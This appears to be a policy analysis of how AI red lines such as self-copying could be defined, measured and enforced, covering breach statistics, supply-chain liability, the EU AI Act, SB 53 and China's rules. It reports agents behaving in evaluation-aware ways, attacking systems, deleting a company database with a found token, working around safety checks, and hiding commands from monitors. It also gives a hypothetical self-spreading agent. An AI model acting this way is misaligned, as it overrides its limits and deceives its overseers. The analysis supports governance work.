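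A model can recognise a test without changing what it does. In Anthropic's own audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for cases where suspicion of a test influenced a concrete choice. The audit found this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

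Testing models in a simulation can make the measured rate of harmful actions too high or too low. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. If they believed this, the simulation may have overstated how often they would do the same to a real company. But Mythos 5 had also called its environment a simulation while it was attacking real systems, so the statement doesn't excuse much.

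Testers can't rely on a model to disclose that it suspects a test. In the UK tests, Opus 4.6 disclosed awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS. Records of real use avoid much of this problem, but they are available only after release.

### Four ways to write the rule

A red line could depend on any single event, a rate above a ceiling, the number of breaches after release, or a company's failure to respond to a breach.

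| Violation | What the accuser must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any single event | That one breach happened | Large companies will violate it even with very low rates |
| A rate above a ceiling | The rate under agreed conditions | Rare behaviours need enormous samples |
| Too many breaches after release | The number of breaches in a set period | Companies that monitor poorly find fewer breaches |
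| Failure to respond | That the company knew, or should have known, and did too little | The first breach goes unpunished |

Suppose a rule is broken if a company's agents copy themselves even once. A large company's agents do this once in a million uses, and customers use them ten million times a month. A small company's agents do it once in 1,000 uses, but customers use them only 100 times a month. The large company is almost certain to break the rule within a month, while the small one has a 9.5% chance, although each use of the small company's agents is 1,000 times more likely to end in a breach.

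That may be the right result if a single breach could kill thousands of people, because the large company creates more danger in total, but it would be harsh for minor harms. To have a 95% chance of a month without a breach, the large company would need a breach rate of about one in 195 million. Demonstrating that rate in advance would take roughly 585 million trials without a breach.

A rule that sets a ceiling on the breach rate treats the two companies' systems equally, but a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the ceiling is one in 1,000 and a tester runs 3,000 independent trials. A system exactly at the ceiling would average three breaches. At the usual 95% standard, a regulator would need at least seven breaches to prove that the rate is too high, and the developer would need zero to prove that it is low enough. With one to six breaches, neither could prove its case,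 so whoever has the burden of proof would lose.

Counting breaches after release measures the harm more directly than a laboratory rate does, but the count depends partly on chance. If the large company averages ten independent breaches a month and the limit is 15, it has about a 5% chance of exceeding the limit in any month, and about a 45% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year, even if its system gets no worse.

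Somebody also has to detect the breaches. If the large company's monitor wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a typical month, when there would be at most ten real breaches. People or a second monitor would have to check the flagged uses. Monitors can also miss breaches, which is why the UK AI Security Institute treats its figures for cheating by models as lower bounds. A low percentage can also amount to a large number. In a September 2026 document covering Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported workarounds of safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, ten million completions could contain almost 1,000 workarounds.

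A rule against failing to respond suits harms that a company can repair. An accuser doesn't need to estimate a rate, because the violation is the company's inaction. The drafters have to decide when the response period begins. In the Philadelphia case, 72 days passed before Anthropic found out about the false tip. If the period began only at discovery, a company could gain time by not looking, so it should begin when a reasonably careful operator would have noticed the problem.

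The company would also have to show that its response worked, which again requires measuring a rate. If the agent used to copy itself once in 1,000 runs, ten clean runs after a repair are almost no evidence that the repair worked, because the old version would have passed the same test 99% of the time. The company would need about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate had fallen.

A treaty could combine these approaches. It could treat any single event as a violation when the harm could be catastrophic, and set a maximum rate in testing and a duty to respond for less serious behaviour.

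### Legal precedents for judging a pattern

International law already covers violations that consist of many acts. Under Article 15 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can commit a breach through a series of acts or omissions that a rule defines as wrongful "in aggregate". The breach occurs once the series is enough to constitute the violation, and it then extends back to the first act or omission. Apartheid is an example, since it requires a system of conduct.

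If a red line prohibited "systematic" self-copying and a tribunal decided that the tenth copy completed the pattern, the violation would date from the first copy, and an accuser could seek a remedy for all ten. Article 15 wouldn't help with a red line that forbids every unauthorised copy, because each would be a separate breach and the accuser wouldn't need to prove a pattern. The article applies to states, so a treaty would have to adopt the same idea separately for companies.

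Article 15 sets no minimum number of acts for a series. In *Ireland v. United Kingdom*, a 1978 case about the treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland, the European Court of Human Rights looked for breaches that were "sufficiently numerous and inter-connected" to form a pattern or system. A statistician would apply a different standard. Claude Opus 4.7's four attacks on one company shared a target and set-up, which would help an accuser argue that the attacks were connected but would make the four runs less informative than four independent trials for estimating a rate.

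The World Trade Organization distinguishes between challenging a measure "as applied" and challenging it "as such". In an as-applied case, one government objects to what another did on a particular occasion, such as the duty it charged on one shipment of steel. In an as-such case, it objects to the underlying rule, regardless of how the other government applies it.

The rule doesn't have to be in writing. In a 2006 dispute over "zeroing", the European Communities challenged how the United States calculated whether foreign companies were selling goods too cheaply. The method ignored sales at higher prices instead of letting them offset the cheap ones. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted that an unwritten method could be challenged as such, but it demanded strong evidence. The complainant had to show exactly what the method consisted of, that it was attributable to the United States, and that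 it applied generally and to future cases.

For AI, the log of the travel company's agent would support an as-applied charge, and the remedy would be to delete the copy and compensate the server's owner. An as-such charge would concern the system's tendency to copy itself, and the remedy would be to change or withdraw the system. The accuser would need to specify which system had the tendency and show that it would persist in future runs, and could do both with a breach rate measured under stated conditions.

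A tendency that appears once in 1,000 runs still differs from a method that officials apply as a matter of policy. Trade law has no threshold for how often a machine must do something by chance before it counts as a rule. If drafters wanted to allow as-such charges against AI systems, they would have to set that rate themselves, and the lower they set it, the more trials it would take to show that a system is below it. A few hundred independent trials can be enough for a limit of one in 100, but a limit of one in a million takes three million.

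## Charging the company that builds or deploys

Only people and organisations can lower a system's breach rate, compensate the owner of a hacked server or answer questions in court, so a company is a more practical defendant than a set of weights or a single agent. But with AI, several companies have usually contributed to a breach, and a rule has to determine which of them should have prevented it.

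### The argument for regulating large developers

In their July 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on the most advanced AI should apply mainly to the large companies that develop it, and less to particular models or uses. They first argue that training compute is a weak measure of danger. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that works through a question before answering. It beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

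Capability now also comes from the scaffold and from the computing power a system uses while it runs. Even the total computing power used in training is getting harder to define, because a law would have to specify whether to count failed runs and the generation of artificial training data. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would avoid these counting problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

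Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk comes from company conduct that no test of a model would reveal. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal check. It might also own two models that are dangerous only together, such as a capable agent without knowledge of how to make pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge.

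They compare AI developers to banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after the drug leaves the factory. AI products are like bank services in this respect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly. The return of Fable 5 in June 2026 also fits the comparison, since Anthropic satisfied the government with a new filter and promises about its conduct.

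Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they accept that a law could combine a company test with a model test, as California's SB 53 does. A covered company would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it trains, stores or deploys. Nobody would have to decide whether an update had created a new model, the kind of question that caused much trouble with missiles.

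Ball and Ramakrishnan make the proposal tentatively. They would keep some rules on models and uses, and they accept that they may be giving companies too large a role. They don't settle what duties companies should have, which could range from basic disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear plants face, partly because they may disagree with each other on this.

### Who would escape, and what the rule would forbid

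A spending threshold leaves out small firms and most people who modify open-weight models. A company that spends $50,000 on removing a downloaded model's refusal to copy itself would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators have little time and expertise, so they should focus on where new dangers are likely to appear first. This argument works for unfamiliar dangers, but not for known ones that have spread. They concede that their approach would not be enough if highly dangerous abilities became common, and that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier.

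The largest spenders may not stay the most important developers either. Caputo (2025) expected in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies would produce leading models if progress stopped depending on enormous training runs. A spending threshold would then miss some of them, much as a compute threshold missed o1-mini.

A developer might also try to divide its spending among affiliates. If it spends $1.8 billion a year, three subsidiaries could each report $600 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Those tests should work for subsidiaries, but they would be harder to apply to two independent companies if one spends $900 million on a base model and the other spends $900 million on training it further.

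The main objection for red lines is that a rule about companies doesn't identify any forbidden behaviour. A developer could file every report on time and still release an agent that copies itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that they were proposing whom to regulate, not what to ban. A treaty could combine the two by forbidding companies to let any system they control copy itself without permission. The company would be the defendant, with the system's behaviour as evidence. That ban should apply to companies of every size, while duties to test and report could depend on how much a company spends.

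### Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. As Brinsa recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the coding tool, PocketOS was using the tool, and a fourth company hosted the data.

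To divide responsibility for an event like this, an investigator would need to know what each party controlled, what it knew or should have known, and whether it could have stopped the agent.

| Party | What it controls | What it is likely to know | How it could stop a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, built-in safeguards and, if it hosts the model, access | Its test results and reports from other customers | Retrain the model, add filters or cut off access, but it can't recall published weights |
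| Modifier | Fine-tuning and any safeguards it removes | Its training data and how the model behaved before and after | Withdraw its version, if it still controls the copies |
| Integrator | The scaffold and default permissions | How the agent behaves for different customers | Change the software or require approval for risky commands |
| Deployer | The task, passwords and connected tools | What its own systems contain and what its logs show | Switch the agent off and cancel its passwords |
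| Cloud host | Servers and accounts | Unusual traffic, but often not what a customer is running | Suspend the server |
| User | The request | What they wanted | Cancel the task, if they are watching |

At PocketOS, it would matter whether staff knew the token could delete a whole volume, and whether Cursor's software could have asked for approval first. One company can also have several roles. The AlienChat developers both built and ran their app.

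A party should have to do more as it learns more. A cloud host can suspend a server in minutes but may not know that an escaped agent is running on it, so it would be fair to charge the host only if it ignored a warning or an obvious sign. A user should be responsible for an escape if they asked the agent to break into a server, but not if they only asked for a backup.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of a system, so that liability for a failed layer goes to whoever controls it. This would help if a single filter failed, but much less in the earlier example, where nearly every breach needed both the new weights and the new scaffold.

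The companies that provide models, build systems and deploy them may also know too little about one another's work. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen these information gaps, and that requiring model providers to disclose information doesn't solve the problem of fragmented responsibility.

Responsibility is harder still to assign when agents from several developers start working together without a person's approval. Srinivasan (2026) lists three options for legislators: make each developer liable for the whole loss, divide the loss among them by fault, or presume that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible. The last option has the advantage of giving that developer a strong reason to record which agents its own agent called and what it told them.

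### A tool that the contract forbade

Suppose a developer sells the travel company a finished maintenance agent. The agent's software runs on the travel company's computers and sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The written terms forbid connecting any tool that can change files on outside computers. An engineer at the travel company connects a file-transfer tool anyway.

The agent finds an old password for a former employee's home computer, deletes her family photographs to make room and copies its software there. The copy uses the travel company's account to reach the model, then spreads to five more home computers before the developer's monitoring flags the unusual traffic. Nobody at the developer acts, and the software spreads to another 35 home computers over the next week.

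The travel company is the obvious party to charge with the first copy, because it chose the tool, knew the terms and left the password where the agent could find it. The developer can cite its ban, but a written ban is a weak precaution if software could have enforced it. The agent has to describe its available tools to the model in each request, so the developer's servers received a description of the forbidden tool from the day the engineer connected it. The developer could have blocked such requests automatically, without anyone reading the travel company's data.

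The case against the developer is much stronger for the last 35 computers, because the developer had been warned and could have cut off the original agent and every copy by disabling one account. The travel company isn't excused either, since its logs and its bill from the developer would probably have shown the extra activity.

The contract lets the developer end the service and perhaps recover money from the travel company. It doesn't settle what either company owes the former employee, who never agreed to it.

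### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

If the former employee lives in the EU, she may have a claim under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls it a complete overhaul of the 1985 directive. A claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

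The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, even if the customer only reaches it over the internet. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and any ability to learn after release. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

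When a company builds another manufacturer's defective component into its product, a person injured as a result can claim from both companies. Each can be liable for the full amount, and the two settle their shares afterwards. The component maker has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the finished product. A model developer could use this defence against a claim over an agent that another company had built badly.

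The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software. If a volunteer group published the weights, the travel company could therefore be liable without the group being liable. The exclusion might not cover a large developer that published the weights free to attract customers, because that might count as a commercial activity.

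A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Under the directive, whether a modification is substantial depends first on product-safety law. The AI Act has its own definition for high-risk AI systems. According to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), a change is substantial under that definition if the provider did not plan for it in its initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

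A website-maintenance agent probably isn't high-risk. If no other safety law sets a threshold, the directive has two conditions of its own:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment.
- The change creates a new hazard, alters the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

The file-transfer tool clearly increases the risk, but the developer's ban suggests that it foresaw customers adding such tools. If its risk assessment mentioned this, the travel company could argue that the modification wasn't substantial and that the developer was still the only manufacturer. The developer would reply that foreseeing a misuse doesn't mean accepting it. The recitals give the developer some support, because they describe any change to a product's risk profile as substantial.

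The ban also does little to show that the tool was outside the developer's control. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by failing to prohibit it, so the developer's position would have been almost as strong without the ban.

Other modifications are also hard to classify. Sun and colleagues cite a proposal to treat system prompts and light fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavy fine-tuning and jailbreaking as substantial. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that this distinction may lead companies to choose prompts over fine-tuning. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that agents that keep learning are also a problem for product-safety law, which assumes that changes happen at distinct moments. The liability directive's recitals partly solve this by treating a product as newly released when learning substantially changes it.

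If both companies count as manufacturers, the travel company can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its tool didn't affect, such as the model's tendency to use a stranger's password. The developer can argue that the agent became defective only when the engineer added the tool. They could test both claims by rerunning the task without the tool. If the agent still broke into outside computers by permitted means, the developer's defence would look weak.

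A court can order the companies to disclose evidence to the former employee and must presume a defect if they refuse. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her loss. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes her.

The recitals even contain a rule similar to the type rules in arms control. For products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices, a court may find one item defective because it belongs to the same production series as another that was proven defective. It is unsettled whether several versions of a model form a "production series".

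### Harm for which nobody may be liable

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. The former employee's photographs qualify, but PocketOS's database would not because it belonged to a business. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

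The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but formally withdrew it in October 2025, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Claims outside the product rules therefore depend mostly on national law. A year after the withdrawal, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring back AI liability rules, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

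*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps remain in US liability for agents, especially for model developers. The main federal hacking law, for example, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when nobody told an agent to break in. It is also unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it is to blame, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, without anybody being legally responsible.

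A victim can still sue a company for carelessness. But a developer that ran the usual tests, and a deployer that followed the developer's instructions, might both show they took reasonable care. In Congress, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

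Ball's proposal for private governance would reduce liability instead. Developers who chose to be certified by private bodies under government oversight would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse. An agent copying itself without being asked would not obviously count as misuse, although a developer could argue that a customer's adding a forbidden tool did.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that courts could adapt existing rules to agents without major changes to the law, since they already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would generally make an American developer liable however careful it had been.

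In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). Google had built the AI and ran the search service, so the court didn't have to choose between a developer and a deployer. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by blaming an AI's autonomy, according to Srinivasan, but a court must still decide which defendant is responsible.

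Breaches during testing may be the hardest to cover. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm before a product's commercial release. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it did not place the product on the market or put it into service. A developer whose unreleased agent escaped from a test could try that defence even if the agent had destroyed someone's files.

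A red line can also be crossed without causing any loss that a court could compensate. If an agent copies itself to an unused server and does nothing else, the server's owner may have little to claim. A rule against self-copying would need its own penalty, such as a fine or an order to stop running the system.

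## What the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and China's rules regulate

Regulators can act without a loss, which courts usually need before they can award compensation. The EU, California and China all have binding rules on advanced AI, but the rules cover different things. The EU's prohibitions cover AI systems and what companies do with them. California's SB 53 covers very large models and the companies that train them. Most Chinese rules cover services that companies offer to the public.

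### The EU's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is probably the closest thing in current law to a list of AI red lines. It bans practices such as harmful manipulation, some kinds of social scoring, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Nearly all of its bans cover placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret "placing on the market", "putting into service" and "use" broadly. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, even if the system is free or available only online. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or starts using its own. Use includes misuse, whether foreseeable or not. An employer that uses AI to infer its staff's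 emotions breaches the ban even if the provider's terms forbid this, unless the purpose is medical or safety-related.

A provider and a deployer can therefore each breach the same prohibition, and one company can be both. An employee who follows the employer's procedures is not a deployer. Neither is someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes, though criminal activity never counts as purely personal. When several companies are involved, the Commission would consider which was best placed to prevent the practice.

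The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Because these are the highest fines in the Act, the Commission thinks the prohibitions should be read narrowly.

The Act doesn't cover systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. It also excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. This exclusion matters for the Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, covered in a later section. Open-source systems get no exemption from Article 5.

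### Systems that could be put to a forbidden use

A general-purpose chatbot that helps people with their tax returns can also manipulate them. The Commission doesn't treat that ability alone as a violation. It expects providers not to release a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used by customers, in a prohibited way.

Providers should build in effective and verifiable safeguards against foreseeable misuse, as far as these are feasible and proportionate. They should also exclude prohibited uses in their contracts and tell customers what human oversight the system needs. Deployers must not bypass the safeguards.

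Technical safeguards work less well when a use is forbidden only in certain settings. Software that infers emotions may be legal in a product test and illegal in an office, and the provider may not know where a customer is using it. The Commission accepts that such a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms and instructions. But if the provider learns that a customer is misusing the system, for example from a complaint or from checks on its own platform, it has to act. The Commission doesn't want it to monitor everything its customers do.

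A contract clause therefore carries more weight when software could not have enforced the same limit. In the earlier example, software could have enforced the ban on the file-transfer tool. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means.

### The bans added in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, videos or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says both apply from 2 December 2026 and notes that the Commission's 2025 guidelines don't cover them. The Commission had not proposed either ban. EU governments first introduced them in their March 2026 negotiating position, according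 to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

The new bans set out more clearly than the older ones what each company has to answer for. A provider breaches them by releasing a system in either of two situations:

- Generating the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of how the provider built the system, nobody has to make significant technical changes to get it, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

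A deployer breaches the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating such material. Generating it by accident is not a breach, even if the provider should have installed better safeguards. Providers may develop a system that can make such images, but they break the law if they release it without adequate safeguards.

The word "reproducible" raises the problem of rates again, because the regulation doesn't say how often a system must produce a forbidden image to qualify. One in ten attempts would be enough, but one in ten million might not be. An accuser would have to repeat the trials and argue about how many successes are enough. Safeguards also have to match the state of the art, so a filter that was adequate in 2026 might not be adequate in 2028, even if the system and its error rate stay the same.

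AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (April 2026), published before the final text, argued that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when third parties misuse or jailbreak their systems. The regulation partly follows this. A provider must prepare for foreseeable ways around its safeguards, such as a well-known jailbreak prompt. But it has a good defence if someone downloads the weights and retrains them to remove the refusals, because that is probably a significant technical modification. The provider's duties after learning of a bypass depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

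Treaty drafters could adapt this wording for self-copying. The travel company did not use its agent for the purpose of self-copying, so it would not be in breach as a deployer. But it assembled the agent from downloaded weights and put it into service, which would make it the system's provider. It would have to show that the copying was not foreseeable and reproducible, or that its safeguards were adequate. Leaving an old password within the agent's reach would weaken that defence.

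### Separate duties for general-purpose models

Article 5 of the AI Act covers systems, while another part covers general-purpose models. A model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The law presumes that a model trained using more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm on a very large scale.

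Providers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties mainly when it meets the one-third compute test described earlier.

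None of these duties prohibits any behavior by the model itself. A provider with a harmless model could breach them by failing to keep the required documents. If a model caused serious harm, a regulator would have to show that the provider had tested it badly, failed to reduce a known risk or failed to report an incident to prove a breach.

The authority in charge also depends on who made the model and who made the system. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Under the 2026 amendments, its AI Office also alone supervises most systems built on such a model if one company or corporate group made both, and AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can inspect offices, demand access to a system and order a company to preserve its data. If unrelated companies made the model and the system, a national authority usually supervises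 the system, so the Commission and that authority might each investigate only part of the same event.

The amendments also include a limited form of the type rules used in arms control. They postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as some that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, later units of the same "type and model" get the same grace period if their design is unchanged. Under SALT II, one flight test made every missile of that type count against its owner. The EU rule favours the provider, since one early sale can exempt thousands of later copies.

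### How SB 53 fits its three definitions together

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its duties depend on three definitions, each of which builds on the one before:

- A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer.
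- A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained such a model, or started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A company that rents a frontier model, or fine-tunes one with little compute, is therefore not a frontier developer. Some frontier models may also have no frontier developer. If one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model's total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but neither company's own share is.

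Because the revenue test includes affiliates, a company can't avoid it by dividing its business. The test still excludes a laboratory that spends $2 billion on training but earned $400 million last year, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold would have covered.

California's SB 53 requires all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. Only large frontier developers face civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation and can be sought only by the state's attorney general.

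Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. If the framework promises never to release a model that can copy itself, releasing one is a violation. SB 53 doesn't ban self-copying itself, so a rival that made no such promise could release the same model without committing this violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

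SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

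SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

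Under SB 53, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A company breaks the law by failing to report an incident. The incident itself isn't a violation, even when the law defines it by something the model did.

Legislators narrowed the definition before passing the bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, one change limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. If the travel company's agent had copied a frontier model's weights to an outside server without killing or injuring anyone, the developer would probably have had nothing to report, since one idle copy falls far short of a catastrophe. Of the four clauses, only the deception clause can apply before any harm occurs.

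### The deception clause

The clause applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them. If developers had to report every deception these tests produced, they would have a reason to run fewer of them, and the state would receive many reports of events in which nothing had gone wrong.

The exclusion is narrower than it may seem, because it doesn't cover all evaluations. Some cases show where the limits probably lie:

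- A developer tests whether a model will switch off its monitor and lie about it, and the model does both. The exclusion applies.
- During a test of coding skill, a model secretly switches off the monitor. The exclusion probably doesn't apply, since nobody designed this test to elicit deception.
- A model hides commands from the monitor while doing real work for the developer's staff, having stated that the job is only a test. The exclusion doesn't apply, because it depends on the actual setting and not on what the model took the setting to be.
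- A model hides commands from a customer's monitor but not from the developer's. The clause doesn't cover this at all, because it requires deception of the developer.

The last case leaves out a lot of ordinary use. An agent running on a customer's computers may deceive the customer for weeks without involving the developer's controls. The same problem arises with published weights, where the developer may have no monitoring to subvert.

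Even deception outside a test counts only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent that conceals an attempt to copy its weights might meet this standard, but one that conceals a skipped software check rarely would. A single event can be enough, though the developer may have to rerun the situation to find out whether the behaviour reflects a persistent tendency. The developer also holds the logs and is the first to judge whether to report the event.

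The drawback of this exclusion is that the best evidence of deception often comes from tests designed to find it. If a model deceived its developer in 90% of such tests, those results alone would not count as a critical safety incident. A large developer might still have to address them under its own framework, but the state would not receive an incident report.

One example of a deceptive technique in the European Commission's guidelines is a system that learns to recognise evaluations, behaves well during them and resumes the undesired behaviour afterwards. Releasing such a system may breach Article 5 of the EU AI Act if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. This kind of deception could therefore lead to a ban on the system in the EU, but at most to a report in California.

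### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments signed in March 2026 gave it much the same definitions as SB 53. They define a large frontier developer by revenue rather than computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

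New York's RAISE Act differs from SB 53 mainly in how quickly developers must disclose an incident. They will have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, and large developers will help pay for it. The law exempts academic research and, unlike SB 53, doesn't protect whistleblowers. As in California, the attorney general enforces the law, and victims can't sue under it, according to IRMI.

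### Who files what in China

China has regulated AI services one type at a time. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, those on deep synthesis (generating or altering text, images, sound or video) in January 2023, and those on generative AI services in August 2023. Each set of rules adds to the filings that companies make with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. The filing duties cover services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which can include a public chatbot.

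| Situation | Who files | What they file |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithm | The company that offers the service, within ten working days of launch | The algorithm's type and use, a self-assessment and a summary for the public |
| Deep synthesis | The company that offers the service, and also the firm that supplies its technology | The same kind of algorithm filing |
| Generative AI service | The company that offers it to the public, including through a programming interface | An algorithm filing and a security assessment. In practice, also the rules for labelling training data, lists of blocked keywords and test questions |
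| App that directly calls a filed model | The app company, with the regulator's local office | A simpler registration that identifies the filed model |

An app company that only calls a filed model does not have to repeat the whole assessment, but it must display the model's name and filing number where users can see them. If it fine-tunes the model first, it will probably need its own filing, which gives companies another reason to prefer prompts to fine-tuning.

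Under the generative AI rules, whoever provides a service is responsible for what it produces, as if they had produced it themselves, and the simpler registration doesn't move that responsibility to the model's developer. A firm that offers its model through a programming interface is also a provider. The rules exclude research and in-house use that doesn't serve the public, so even a very capable model can fall outside them until someone offers it as a service.

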